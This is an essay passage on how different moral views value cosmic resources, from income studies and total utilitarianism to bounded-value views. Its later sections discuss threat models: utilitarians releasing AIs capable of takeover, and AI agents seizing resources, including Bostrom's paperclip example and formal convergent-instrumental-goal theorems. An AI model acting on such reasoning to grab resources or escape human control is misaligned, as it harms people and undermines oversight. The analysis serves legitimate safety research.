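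Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested how much people care about relative income in *Is more always better?* (1998). They asked people to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In the first, the participant would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and in the second, $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their possible income to earn more than others. The participants were staff and students at a school of public health, and the choice was hypothetical, so the exact share may not mean much. But the result shows that at least some people will give up a lot of consumption for rank.

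Unlike linear values, a desire for rank creates a demand for resources that depends on what others have. Someone who only wants to own the most solar systems can be fully satisfied with two if everyone else has one, but might want a billion galaxies if a rival has almost as many. An agreement to stop competing could therefore leave everyone's rank unchanged and save the resources they would have used to compete.

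Status doesn't have to depend on resources. Chess players compete for a title that uses hardly any matter. A civilization that awarded its honours for music would have much less reason to expand than one that awarded them for owning stars. Wealth may confer status today partly because it is scarce and useful, and that could change if everyone had plenty.

### From salaries to galaxies

All of this evidence comes from a very narrow range of wealth. An income of $500,000 is about 33 times an income of $15,000, or about one and a half tenfold increases. The Sun's power is more than thirteen tenfold increases above what humanity controls today, and the power of the whole reachable universe is another 21 above that. Predicting the value of resources on that scale from income data means extending the trend to more than twenty times the measured range, counted in tenfold increases.

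There is some reason to think the link between income and well-being would weaken at extreme levels of wealth. Killingsworth found that people's sense of control over their lives could account for 74% of the link between income and how they felt, and trouble paying bills for 38%, though the two overlap. If money helps mainly by giving people control and security, it is hard to see what a second galaxy would add. But someone in 1700 would have failed to predict most of what people do with modern incomes, and we may be just as unable to predict how people would use far greater wealth.

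The people in these studies also have human bodies and brains, so they can eat only so much and stay awake for only so long, and they get used to almost everything. Their descendants might be able to think faster, live for millions of years and never get bored, in which case they could use far more resources. They might also remove the craving for more and be happy with very little.

People's wants already change without technology for redesigning them. Bain and Bongiorno found that more Americans wanted wealth in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and in the lottery study, younger people were more likely to choose the top prize. If wants can shift that much within a few decades, present-day answers are a weak guide to what people would want if they could redesign their desires.

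Finally, most of these studies asked people about their own lives. In Bain's survey, those who chose $100 billion were more likely than other respondents to say they would use it to help people, although they didn't rank helping others higher among their values. Keynes similarly thought it would still be reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself. A person who needs only $10 million for an ideal life could still want a galaxy's worth of resources for everyone else.

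## Total utilitarianism and the case for using every reachable star

Someone could want almost unlimited resources for others if those others include everyone who could ever live. Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total wellbeing, with suffering counting as negative.

### Why the value of territory adds up

Total utilitarianism judges outcomes by total wellbeing, which is the number of lives multiplied by their average wellbeing, so 300 people at level 4 are as good as 200 people at level 6. Each life counts equally, wherever it is. The view also satisfies separability, the principle that the value of what happens in one region does not depend on what exists elsewhere, so we can value each region separately and add the results. At very large scales one region of space is much like another, so value is linear in the number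 of regions. If the best use of one region is worth b, the best use of R such regions is worth b × R.

The agent with v = ln(1 + R) illustrates how much depends on separability. Its second galaxy adds only 2.7% as much value as its first. If both galaxies hold equally many people with equally good lives, each person in the second adds 2.7% as much value as each person in the first, just because other people exist far away. The value of settling a new galaxy could also depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant.

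MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that only linear views are separable at large scales. On a separable view, we can tell how good the lives in one region are without looking at the rest of the universe. Regions can still affect each other. For example, a medicine invented in one galaxy might cure people in another.

### Lives lost to delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many lives we lose by leaving stars unused. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which has about 10^13 stars. He assumed that machines around one star could do 10^42 operations per second and that simulating a human brain takes at most about 10^17. The machines around each star could then run 10^25 minds at once, and those across the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer for every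 second.

That figure assumes that simulated minds would have experiences like ours. Bostrom's more cautious estimate assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second. Both estimates assume that the lives would be worth living. Even if part of what matters, such as diversity, has diminishing returns, the rest could still add up to an enormous amount.

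Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying expansion by a few decades loses a tiny share of the total possible value, while a catastrophe that ended civilization could lose all of it. By his estimate, reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's later figures imply about fifty million years if we count only the loss from galaxies that move out of reach. A civilization that stays at home for a million years may therefore still want to use every star it can reach.

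Bostrom also considered people who care only about those who are alive now or will exist anyway. They think extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, and they don't count the trillions of people who would never be born as a loss. They might still want a lot of space if some people alive now could live long enough to use it. Bostrom doubted that extra wealth does much for the rich today, but he thought future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, perhaps without sharply diminishing returns. Someone with this view must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive.

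In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to AI far more capable than humans. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that existing people should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. In the paper's online post, he stresses that he left out the impersonal perspective, from which reducing existential risk comes first. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Advice about how fast to develop such AI can thus reverse depending on whose interests are counted, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

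### Why scale is not enough

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, linear values imply that a civilization that stops at the edge of the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible, even if its society were perfect. This assumes that nobody else would put the other galaxies to very good use. The assumption matters because a total utilitarian doesn't care who creates the wellbeing, and so would see no gain in reaching a galaxy first if aliens would fill it with equally good lives.

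Even a civilization that reached every galaxy it could would fall far short of the best possible future if it used them poorly. If value adds up region by region, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best possible future repeats that arrangement as many times as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it could be anything from a planet with a long history to a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They expect a few uses of resources to be far better than almost all others. If the best use were a million times as good as an ordinary one, putting 20,000 galaxies to the best use would produce as much value as putting all 20 billion to the ordinary one.

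The evidence for such large differences includes a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds very unlike ours, and people may be unable to measure their own experiences on such a scale. But a linear agent that is unsure whether some uses of its resources are vastly better than others should still care a great deal about finding out before it commits them.

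### Tiny chances of enormous futures

Linear values can also lead to fanaticism, the ranking of a tiny chance of an enormous good above a very large good that is certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a choice between a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system and a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future across the reachable universe and otherwise ends in human extinction. With 2 × 10^21 solar systems at stake, each used equally well, the gamble has more than 10^16 times the expected value of the utopia, but hardly anyone would want their government to take it.

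*Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* gives the more personal example of a potion that almost certainly kills you but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you a trillion years of happy life. The average result is a thousand years of life, so someone who aims only to maximize expected years should drink it.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that refusing all such gambles is also problematic, because it means turning down trades that look very attractive. Suppose you start with a guaranteed prize and can repeatedly multiply it by ten, each time cutting your chance of winning by a thousandth of its current value. Each trade looks excellent, but after about 11,500 of them your chance of winning is only 0.001%. To avoid ending up there, you have to stop somewhere, and it's hard to say why one trade was fine and the next was not.

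Wilkinson also argues that avoiding fanaticism makes our rankings depend on remote events that our choices can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. This argument appeals to separability, the same intuition that made value linear. But separability doesn't reliably support fanaticism, because some plausible general versions of it count against fanaticism. According to a *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues for a middle position, in which our incomplete preferences neither require nor forbid fanatical choices. He thinks people sceptical of fanaticism should adopt this position instead of ruling fanatical choices out.

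The objection is a strong reason not to stake civilization on a tiny chance of reaching the stars. But if Armstrong and Sandberg are right about the probes, the chance of success may not be tiny. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a thousand could still value the remaining outcomes linearly and send probes to every galaxy.

### Whether more happy lives make the world better

The best-known objection to total utilitarianism is that it implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This is the claim that, for any world full of excellent lives, a world in which every life is barely worth living would be better if it had enough people.

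The repugnant conclusion is hard to avoid. If a world has ten billion people at a wellbeing of 100, adding another ten billion at 80 without affecting anyone else doesn't seem to make it worse. Bringing everyone to 92 would then raise the total and make people equal, which seems better. So twenty billion people at 92 must be better than ten billion at 100. After 56 rounds of these changes in the same proportions, everyone's wellbeing is below 1 and the population is about 7 × 10^26. At ten billion people per star, they would need less than a ten-thousandth of the stars in the reachable universe.

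A total utilitarian wouldn't necessarily fill space with lives barely worth living, because the same resources might produce more wellbeing in fewer, better lives. Rejecting the repugnant conclusion doesn't necessarily reduce the demand for stars. On critical-level views, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some threshold, α. The value of a population is then N × (Q − α), where N is the number of people and Q is their average wellbeing. A high enough threshold avoids the repugnant conclusion, but value is still proportional to N for a given Q, and twice as many stars can hold twice as many people above the threshold.

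Judging worlds by average wellbeing would remove the demand to use every reachable star, since one happy planet would be as good as a billion equally happy ones. But that view has a worse implication. If the only person alive were in agony, it would count creating a million more people in very slightly milder agony as an improvement.

A different objection is that creating a happy person benefits nobody, because the person wouldn't otherwise have existed to miss out. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. If Narveson is right, an empty galaxy is no loss unless somebody who exists anyway could use it. But most people think it would be bad to create someone whose life was nothing but suffering, so supporters of neutrality must explain why misery counts against creating a life if happiness doesn't count in favour of it.

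In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that makes them unable to have children, so human history ends with them. He asks whether this would be bad and whether they would have acted wrongly. Someone could think the loss of all future generations was terrible and still think nobody had a duty to have children.

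### From ranking outcomes to having duties

Total utilitarianism, as defined here, only ranks outcomes. It implies a duty to settle the universe only if we add a further claim, such as that people must always bring about the best outcome they can. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone with linear values could rank fanatical gambles as better and still hold that taking them is forbidden. They also find the ranking itself troubling.

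People often reject a duty to do as much good as possible because it would demand too much of them. That objection is weaker here, since launching the probes might take only as much energy as the Sun emits in a few hours. A civilization that thought more happy lives were better, and could create them with almost no sacrifice, would need some other reason not to. It might think it has no right to decide the fate of distant galaxies, refuse to create people whose lives it couldn't oversee, or deny that it is responsible for making the universe better.

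### Hendrycks's objection

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, warns in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. If AIs can feel, and can get more wellbeing than humans from the same resources, total utilitarianism favours giving those resources to the AIs. Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call such beings super-beneficiaries, though the older philosophical term is "utility monsters".

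Hendrycks describes a compromise from that paper in which these AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%, and he likens the human share to a terrarium. But 0.01% of the reachable universe is two million galaxies, so humans with satiable wants would lose almost nothing by accepting. His better objection is that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. People might have to choose between guaranteeing human survival and preserving the chance of a vast AI civilization, and he thinks some utilitarians would choose the second. For instance, if the public voted to keep humans in charge, these utilitarians might release AIs capable of taking over.

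The argument for safety in *Astronomical Waste* doesn't rule this out, because it supports protecting any civilization that would fill the galaxies with good lives, whether or not its members are human. It is much less clear how many people in the industry think this way. Hendrycks cites one researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior. Hendrycks also accepts that the influential people he names may not endorse extinction at all.

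Commenters in the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* replied that a utilitarian can have good reasons to want humans to survive and stay in control. AIs might have no wellbeing, or might suffer, or might pursue goals that have nothing to do with anyone's happiness. These are strong reasons for caution now, but they depend on facts about AIs, so a total utilitarian who became confident that AIs would flourish would no longer have them. One of these commenters also complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too.

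As an alternative, Hendrycks's *Eigenism* (2026) proposes weighting each being's wellbeing by how much of one's own identity that being carries, such as shared memories and relationships. Utilitarianism is the special case in which everyone has the same weight. Hendrycks makes the weights shares of a fixed total, so a galaxy of new strangers doesn't add value just by containing more people. The weights also tend to shrink over time as information degrades, which works like a discount rate. Someone with these values would have much less reason than a utilitarian to fill distant galaxies.

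The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had already criticized the theory in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. If copies of a person share a fixed amount of concern, creating a million more copies of someone who is being tortured is hardly bad at all. By Hendrycks's own illustrative figures, you should also care about yourself about 360 billion times as much as you care about a foreign stranger. These are serious problems for the theory, but someone could reject it and still accept Hendrycks's warning about utilitarians.

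### A chance of infinite value

All of this assumes a total utilitarian would try to create as much finite wellbeing as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a total utilitarian might instead try to maximize the chance of creating an infinite amount. It would then be much like Salamon's genome-copying AI, which put long-shot physics experiments ahead of everything it could do by ordinary means.

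Resources would have steeply diminishing returns, because the civilization would try the most promising ideas first. Suppose the best experiment has a 1% chance of success and each later one has half the chance of the one before. The first ten experiments would then provide about 99.9% of the total chance of success. If each needed one solar system, a total utilitarian could get nearly everything they wanted from ten solar systems.

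A civilization seeking infinite value might keep expanding even if each additional galaxy helped less than the last. If infinite value outweighs everything finite, even a minute increase in the chance of getting it is worth more than all the ordinary uses of a galaxy, so the civilization would keep taking galaxies for as long as they raised that chance at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that the returns would diminish. On some ways of comparing infinite amounts, one can be larger than another, so a civilization that could create infinite value might want every star in order to create more of it.

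## Moral views on which value has an upper bound

Someone who cares equally about everyone who could ever live might think that a billion happy planets are not a billion times as good as one. If value has an upper bound, a civilization might be able to achieve nearly all possible value with a small part of the universe. Whether it could depends on how high the bound is and whose lives count toward it.

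### Lives that add less and less

In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) argued that adding people is worth more when there are few people than when there are many. Sider (1991) explains in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* that Hurka compared people with endangered species, whose last few members we work hard to save simply because there are so few.

Philosophers call such theories variable-value views. In a simple version, the value of a population is

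Q × g(N),

where Q is average wellbeing, N is the number of people, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly toward a ceiling. In a small population g is nearly proportional to N, so the view agrees with total utilitarianism. In a very large population g hardly changes, and only the average matters.

Suppose g(N) = N/(N + 10^12) and ten billion people live around each star. A civilization then gets 1% of the way to the ceiling on g with one star, halfway with a hundred stars, and 99% of the way with 10,000. After that, it can do much more good only by making lives better. But the formula puts no limit on Q, so if each person could use a whole galaxy to live a better life, there would still be a moral reason to take galaxies.

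In *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, Ng (1989) described a similar theory but concluded that total utilitarianism is right for impartial comparisons between future generations.

In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (2021), Spears and Stefánsson tested how little value such views can give to extra people. In one version they studied, g(N) = N^α with α between 0 and 1, which flattens but has no ceiling. They assumed that adding one excellent life by today's standards, such as a typical professor's in a rich country, wouldn't make the world worse. If people over the whole of history are on average five times as well off as the professor, the extra life lowers the average, and α must be at least 0.8 for the increase in population to make up for that. With α at 0.8 and equally good lives everywhere, twenty billion galaxies are about 170 million times as good as one.

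A view with a ceiling can't satisfy that assumption at every population size. Once g is nearly flat, adding a professor to a population of much happier people lowers Q by a larger fraction than it raises g, so the world gets worse. Avoiding this requires g to keep rising until the population is at least as large as it will ever be, which means a very high ceiling for a civilization that could fill galaxies.

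### The Saturation View

*The Saturation View* (2026) is a Forethought draft by MacAskill that came out of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. It starts from the thought that the total utilitarian's ideal future would be impoverished because it would repeat one arrangement of matter everywhere. A universe that replayed one wonderful moment forever would leave out all the others. The draft therefore takes five steps to make value depend on variety as well as wellbeing.

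1. Every experience has a type, which covers what it is like (joyful or calm, visual or auditory, simple or complex) but not how good it is.
2. Similar types lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart, so that all the possible types form a landscape.
3. A good experience adds to the score of its own place in the landscape and of places nearby, in proportion to its wellbeing.
4. Each region's contribution to the value of the world rises with its score, but more and more slowly, and it can never exceed a cap.
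5. The value of the world is the sum of these contributions, minus a matching sum for bad experiences.

MacAskill illustrates this with nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid. A cell with score x contributes x/(x + 1) to the world's value, which is always less than 1. Suppose all experiences are of the type in the middle of the top row, and their total wellbeing is 18. The score spreads equally over that cell and the five cells that touch it. Each gets 3 and contributes 3/4, so the world is worth 4.5. Doubling the number of these experiences gives each cell 6 and raises the value only to about 5.1. Adding more copies could never raise it to 6, because the bottom row would still be empty and each of the other six cells contributes less than 1.

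If the second batch of experiences is instead of the type in the middle of the bottom row, every cell gets some value and the world is worth 7.1, out of a maximum of 9. This varied world is nearly 40% better than the other, although wellbeing is the same in both.

An upper bound on value also rules out fanaticism, since a certain good worth half the maximum beats any gamble with less than a 50% chance of success. MacAskill avoids the repugnant conclusion by also assuming that barely good experiences can fill only a small part of the landscape.

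### How much space variety needs

The real landscape would be much larger than nine cells. According to Forethought, getting close to the ceiling would intuitively take trillions of trillions (say, 10^24) of different forms of life or experience. The demand for space also depends on how many copies of each form are needed to get a region halfway to its cap. The draft considers the possibility that this number is trillions of trillions of trillions, or 10^36.

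We can convert these figures into numbers of stars using Bostrom's two estimates, 10^25 simulated minds or ten billion biological people per star. The table shows what a civilization would need to get halfway to the upper bound, assuming that each mind has one experience per second and that the types are too different to overlap.

| Copies needed of each type | With simulated minds | With biological people |
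|---|---|---|
| 1 | One star for a tenth of a second | One star for 3 million years |
| 10^18 | One star for 3 billion years | 3,000 galaxies for 10 billion years |
| 10^36 | 3 million galaxies for 10 billion years | More than the reachable universe |

We can infer very little from the number of types alone. Someone with this view could be content with one star or want millions of galaxies, depending on when copies start to lose their value, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

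MacAskill prefers a version in which copies keep almost all their value until there are a huge number of them. One formula he suggests is x/(1 + x^10)^(1/10), which stays within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line up to halfway to the cap. A civilization with these values would want each new galaxy about as much as its first until it neared the cap, and would then suddenly lose interest in acquiring more.

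Settling more space wouldn't be enough, either. In a follow-up post, also titled *The Saturation View*, MacAskill points out that a future full of joyful and very diverse human-like lives might still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if it contained no alien or artificial kinds of mind. A civilization around one star that explored strange forms of experience might do more good than one that filled a galaxy with people like us.

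### Counting everyone in the universe

A moral view that puts an upper bound on the value of the whole universe can have much the same implications as a linear view, because lives elsewhere in the universe also count toward the bound.

Take average utilitarianism, which judges worlds by average wellbeing. Suppose M people exist whatever we do, with an average wellbeing of c, and we add n people with an average of q. The overall average rises by

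n(q − c)/(M + n).

If nobody else exists, M is zero and the size of our population makes no difference. But if M is much larger than n, the denominator hardly changes as n grows, so the gain is nearly proportional to n. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) proves that as the background population grows, both average and variable-value views converge to a critical-level view whose threshold is the background average.

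They illustrate this by comparing saving a future of 10^17 people, each with a wellbeing of 2, with raising the average wellbeing of ten billion living people from 1 to 1.5. With no background population, average utilitarianism makes saving the future about twice as valuable. With 10^13 background lives at an average wellbeing of zero, it is 4,000 times as valuable. With 10^20 such lives, it is 40 million times as valuable, which is almost exactly the ratio on the critical-level view.

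The background population includes animals as well as the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and 5 × 10^20 vertebrates in the last 500 million years. If we weight the mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, they still come to about 2 × 10^13 human equivalents.

These numbers are huge compared with the present human population but small compared with the population of a settled galaxy. If ten billion people lived around one star at any time, each for a century, there would be 10^18 lives in ten billion years, so 500 stars would match all the vertebrates. Too few beings have lived on Earth to make the view nearly linear for a civilization deciding whether to settle a second galaxy. The view would be nearly linear only if an enormous number of people lived elsewhere,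 probably in many other large civilizations.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think there may well be that many. Suppose value is R/(R + 1), where R is the number of well-used solar systems in the universe, and that others already have a thousand times as many as humanity could ever reach. The last system humanity settled would then add only 0.2% less value than the first.

Not every bounded function behaves this way. With the function 1 − e^(−R), each system adds 37% as much value as the one before, however many already exist elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument therefore works only if the curve keeps getting straighter as R grows, or if its upper bound is so high that everything humanity could add is small by comparison.

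Even where the argument works, the gains are proportional but tiny. In the example with R/(R + 1), everything humanity could ever do would add about 5 × 10^-28 of the maximum value. A civilization that cared only about this value would still expand, because the energy it used would be worth even less. But if its members also cared about their own comfort on a separate scale, the slightest inconvenience might stop them from expanding.

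Acting like a linear agent doesn't always mean wanting to expand. On the average view, adding happy people is good if most of the background consists of small wild animals, whose average wellbeing is probably close to zero. But if the background consists mostly of aliens who are much happier than we are, every galaxy we fill makes the universe worse. Tarsney and Thomas say that in the alien case the background average could be anything from very low to very high.

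This dependence on strangers brings back the objection about ancient Egypt. In Sider's example, someone can create a hermit who will have a good life and never meet anyone. On Hurka's theory, whether this improves the world can depend on how happy the Egyptians were. Sider constructs, but doesn't endorse, a variant that avoids this result. It ranks happy people from the best off down and divides each person's wellbeing by successively higher powers of a number slightly above 1, so another happy person always makes the world better. But it gives the best-off people the most weight, and the Egyptians still affect how two hermits compare.

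We could instead ignore everyone our choices can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. It also means that people who choose at different times count different people, so two people who accept the same theory and know the same facts can end up with a result that both think is worse than another they could have had.

The Saturation View has a better answer, since the Egyptians' experiences affect the value of those we might create only if the two are similar. If trillions of exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, it seems natural to think that another replica would add less value than something new.

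But an infinite universe might already contain every kind of experience countless times. Every region would then be full, so nothing humanity did could add value. Forethought's draft accepts that we may well live in such a world, and suggests using infinitely small numbers so that another good experience still counts as an improvement. An infinitely small improvement could only decide between options that were otherwise equally good, so it would give a civilization no reason to expand if anything else it valued counted against expanding.

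### Ceilings on what humanity adds

We can avoid these problems by putting the ceiling on the difference humanity makes instead of on the value of the universe as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such a ceiling would be low if it matched our moral intuitions. They describe a common-sense utopia, a society like ours but with abundance and without our most glaring faults. MacAskill guesses that having one in our solar system would put us more than halfway to the ceiling. If he is right, a civilization with this view could get most of what it wanted within its own solar system.

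However, on these views, a plan can rank higher even though it is worse for the universe. Suppose it is equally likely that aliens have created 0 or 10 units of value. Plan A adds 5 units either way, so the universe ends up with 5 or 15. Plan B adds 16 units if the aliens created nothing and none if they created 10, so the universe ends up with 16 or 10. Plan B has both the higher best case and the higher worst case. But if we score humanity's contribution x as x/(x + 1), Plan A's expected score is 0.83 and Plan B's is only 0.47.

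A view with an upper bound on value must also specify how to combine good and bad. Let f(x) = x/(x + 1), where x is measured in solar systems' worth of good or bad things, so that one very good system has half the maximum value. Adding goods and bads separately gives f(goods) − f(bads), and adding them jointly gives f(goods − bads). Suppose one future has ten units of good and one of bad, and a second has five units of good and no bad. The first scores 0.41 and the second 0.83 if goods and bads are added separately, so the second is better. If they are added jointly, the scores are 0.90 and 0.83, and the first is better.

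Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilization that has spread to 10^22 stars and uses just one part in 10^22 of its resources for bad things, such as suffering. That is one solar system's worth, which is halfway to the limit on badness. If good and bad things are totaled separately, this future scores only about half the maximum even when the good things reach their limit, about the same as a single perfect solar system would.

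On this view, a civilization that can't get rid of every evil has a reason to stay small. If a small, fixed share s of its resources always goes to bad things, the best number of solar systems is very close to 1/√s.

| Share of resources going to bad things | Best number of systems | Value at that size | Value at 10^22 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.82 | almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.998 | almost 0 |
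| 1 in 10^22 | 10^11 (a galaxy) | almost 1 | 0.5 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible that badness has no limit. The best sizes are then about the same, but exceeding them is much worse, because the harm keeps growing after the good has levelled off. A civilization could safely expand further only if it reduced the share of bad things as it grew.

When goods and bads are added jointly, enough good can make up for any fixed amount of bad. But this also makes the value of a vast future depend on tiny changes. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering cancel out some larger number of happy galaxies, so that the total value is zero. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then take the world more than halfway to the best it could be. That is hard to believe, since the million galaxies of suffering would still be there.

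### Whose lives count for less

On any of these views, people born later can add less value than people born earlier, even if their lives are just as good. A person born when total value is near its upper bound may find it insulting that her existence hardly improves the world.

MacAskill replies in part that, on his preferred version, two identical blissful lives are almost twice as good as one, and copies lose their value only when there are vastly more of them. He also prefers to count experiences rather than whole lives, because counting lives could favour helping people with unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even if the ordinary people were worse off. These choices make the problem remote for anyone alive today, but a civilization with 10^40 members would still face it.

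The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from a uniform world to a varied one can make some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answers that the same is true of protecting nature or art for its own sake. He adds that few of us would choose to relive our single best moment forever rather than have different moments that are each a little less good. Someone who thinks that only benefits to people matter will not accept the comparison with nature. The comparison with a single life is also weaker than it looks, because the person who gives up the best moment also enjoys the variety.

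MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his Saturation View is how it treats suffering. If the badness of suffering is also capped, then in a world that already contains enough of one kind of torment, adding much more makes the world barely worse. Adding that torment along with one barely good life could even make the world better. He could leave the badness of suffering uncapped, but then a tiny chance of enough extra suffering would outweigh everything else, which is the kind of fanaticism he wanted to avoid.

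It is also hard to justify putting the ceiling in one place rather than another. Variable-value views give no reason for g to flatten at a trillion people instead of 10^30. The Saturation View does better, because value stops increasing when there are no new kinds of good experience to create. But MacAskill says we shouldn't read too much into the landscape and can choose its structure to fit our moral judgments, so the size of the ceiling still depends on the intuitions it was meant to explain.

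Someone who is unsure whether value has an upper bound may still want to expand beyond the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a person who has equal confidence in a linear view and each of two bounded ones. If extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1 on each view, a common-sense utopia in our solar system might score 0.8 on both bounded views but only 0.0001 on the linear one. The average is 0.53, so almost half of the possible value would still lie beyond the solar system. This result depends on putting all three views on the same scale from 0 to 1, which they think is arbitrary. They argue that the more plausible ways of comparing the views give the linear one even more influence.

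## Why a capped goal can still call for more resources

An agent that knows exactly what its cap is may still seek more resources because it is unsure whether it has reached it. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. One factory could make them all, but the AI still couldn't be certain that it had counted correctly, or that it wasn't hallucinating or relying on false memories. Building more sensors and computers to check again would make success slightly more likely, so checking has a higher expected value than stopping. This remains true after every check, so an AI that reasoned this way could keep turning planets into equipment for counting paperclips.

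Bostrom had made a similar argument in 2012 about an AI whose goal is 32 paperclips. In his version, the AI would go on testing only if this had no relevant downside and nothing else it could do had a higher expected value. He also wrote that an AI whose goals concerned only its home planet could turn matter from elsewhere into computers that work out better ways of arranging that planet.

### When checking stops

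Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, so the expected value is the probability of success. The AI starts with a 10^-6 chance of having made a mistake. Each expansion of its equipment divides that chance by ten but adds a 10^-8 chance of ruining the goal, perhaps through an accident that destroys some of the paperclips. The table gives the risks in chances per billion.

| Expansions | Undetected mistake | Goal ruined by expanding | Total risk of failure |
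|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 40 | 40.1 |

The AI stops after two expansions, slightly below its ceiling, because a third would remove a 9-in-a-billion risk of failure and add a 10-in-a-billion risk. If expanding had no risk or other downside, the AI would never stop, even though its goal is capped.

How much of the universe this takes depends on the size of each expansion. Suppose the first needs one solar system and each later one needs ten times as many as the last. Two expansions then take 11 systems. If each expansion carried a risk of only 10^-15, the AI would make nine of them and take about 111 million systems. It would take more than a galaxy only if the risk per expansion were below 9 × 10^-18, and more than half of the reachable universe only if the risk were below 9 × 10^-28. An AI that worries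 about false memories seems unlikely to be that confident that its own engineering is safe.

The cap limits the risks the AI will take. No amount of checking could add more than a millionth to its expected value, so it would refuse any plan with more than a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the goal.

The example also assumes that more equipment keeps finding more mistakes. Doubt is a reason to expand only if more resources would reduce it, and they may not. If the AI has misunderstood what counts as a paperclip, or if every computer it builds has the same fault, a thousand further checks will give the same wrong answer.

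### Resources that cost nothing to take

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models mathematically when an agent will take resources from places it doesn't care about. The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each. Resources can include energy, matter or technology, and having more of them makes more actions available. The agent adds up the value it places on the final state of each region and picks a plan with the highest total.

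An agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally. It might still go there to collect something it can use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields extra. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually collect more energy than it takes to build them. The machines on Mercury in Armstrong and Sandberg's design are another example.

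The first theorem gives conditions under which the agent loses nothing by taking resources from a region it is indifferent to. If a cheap lunch there would not interfere with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from that region.

According to the second theorem, if the extra resources would let the agent achieve a better outcome elsewhere than it could without them, then every one of its best plans takes resources from that region. A third theorem extends this to regions the agent cares about a little. The agent will still take resources there if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose by changing the region.

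Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Every region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others.

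In a simple example, an agent has two regions of three bits each. It wants 1s in region A, which starts as 000, and is indifferent to region B, which starts as 101. If it uses only A, the best it can do is burn one bit and use the energy to change another, which leaves a single 1. If it burns all three bits in B, it can turn A into 111, so every best plan burns all of B.

An agent that cares about B may still change it against the wishes of anyone who lives there and likes it as it is. If each 1 in B is worth a quarter as much as a 1 in A, the agent still burns all of B. If each 1 in B is worth twice as much, the agent sets B to 111 and burns bits in A to get the resources for the change.

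### A satisfied agent

The second theorem applies only if more resources make a better outcome possible. Suppose A already reads 111 and the agent wants nothing else. Extra energy can't improve on that, so the theorem gives the agent no reason to burn B. The first theorem still applies, so burning B would do the agent no harm either. The agent is therefore indifferent, like the one described earlier, and the slightest drawback would be enough to stop it from burning B.

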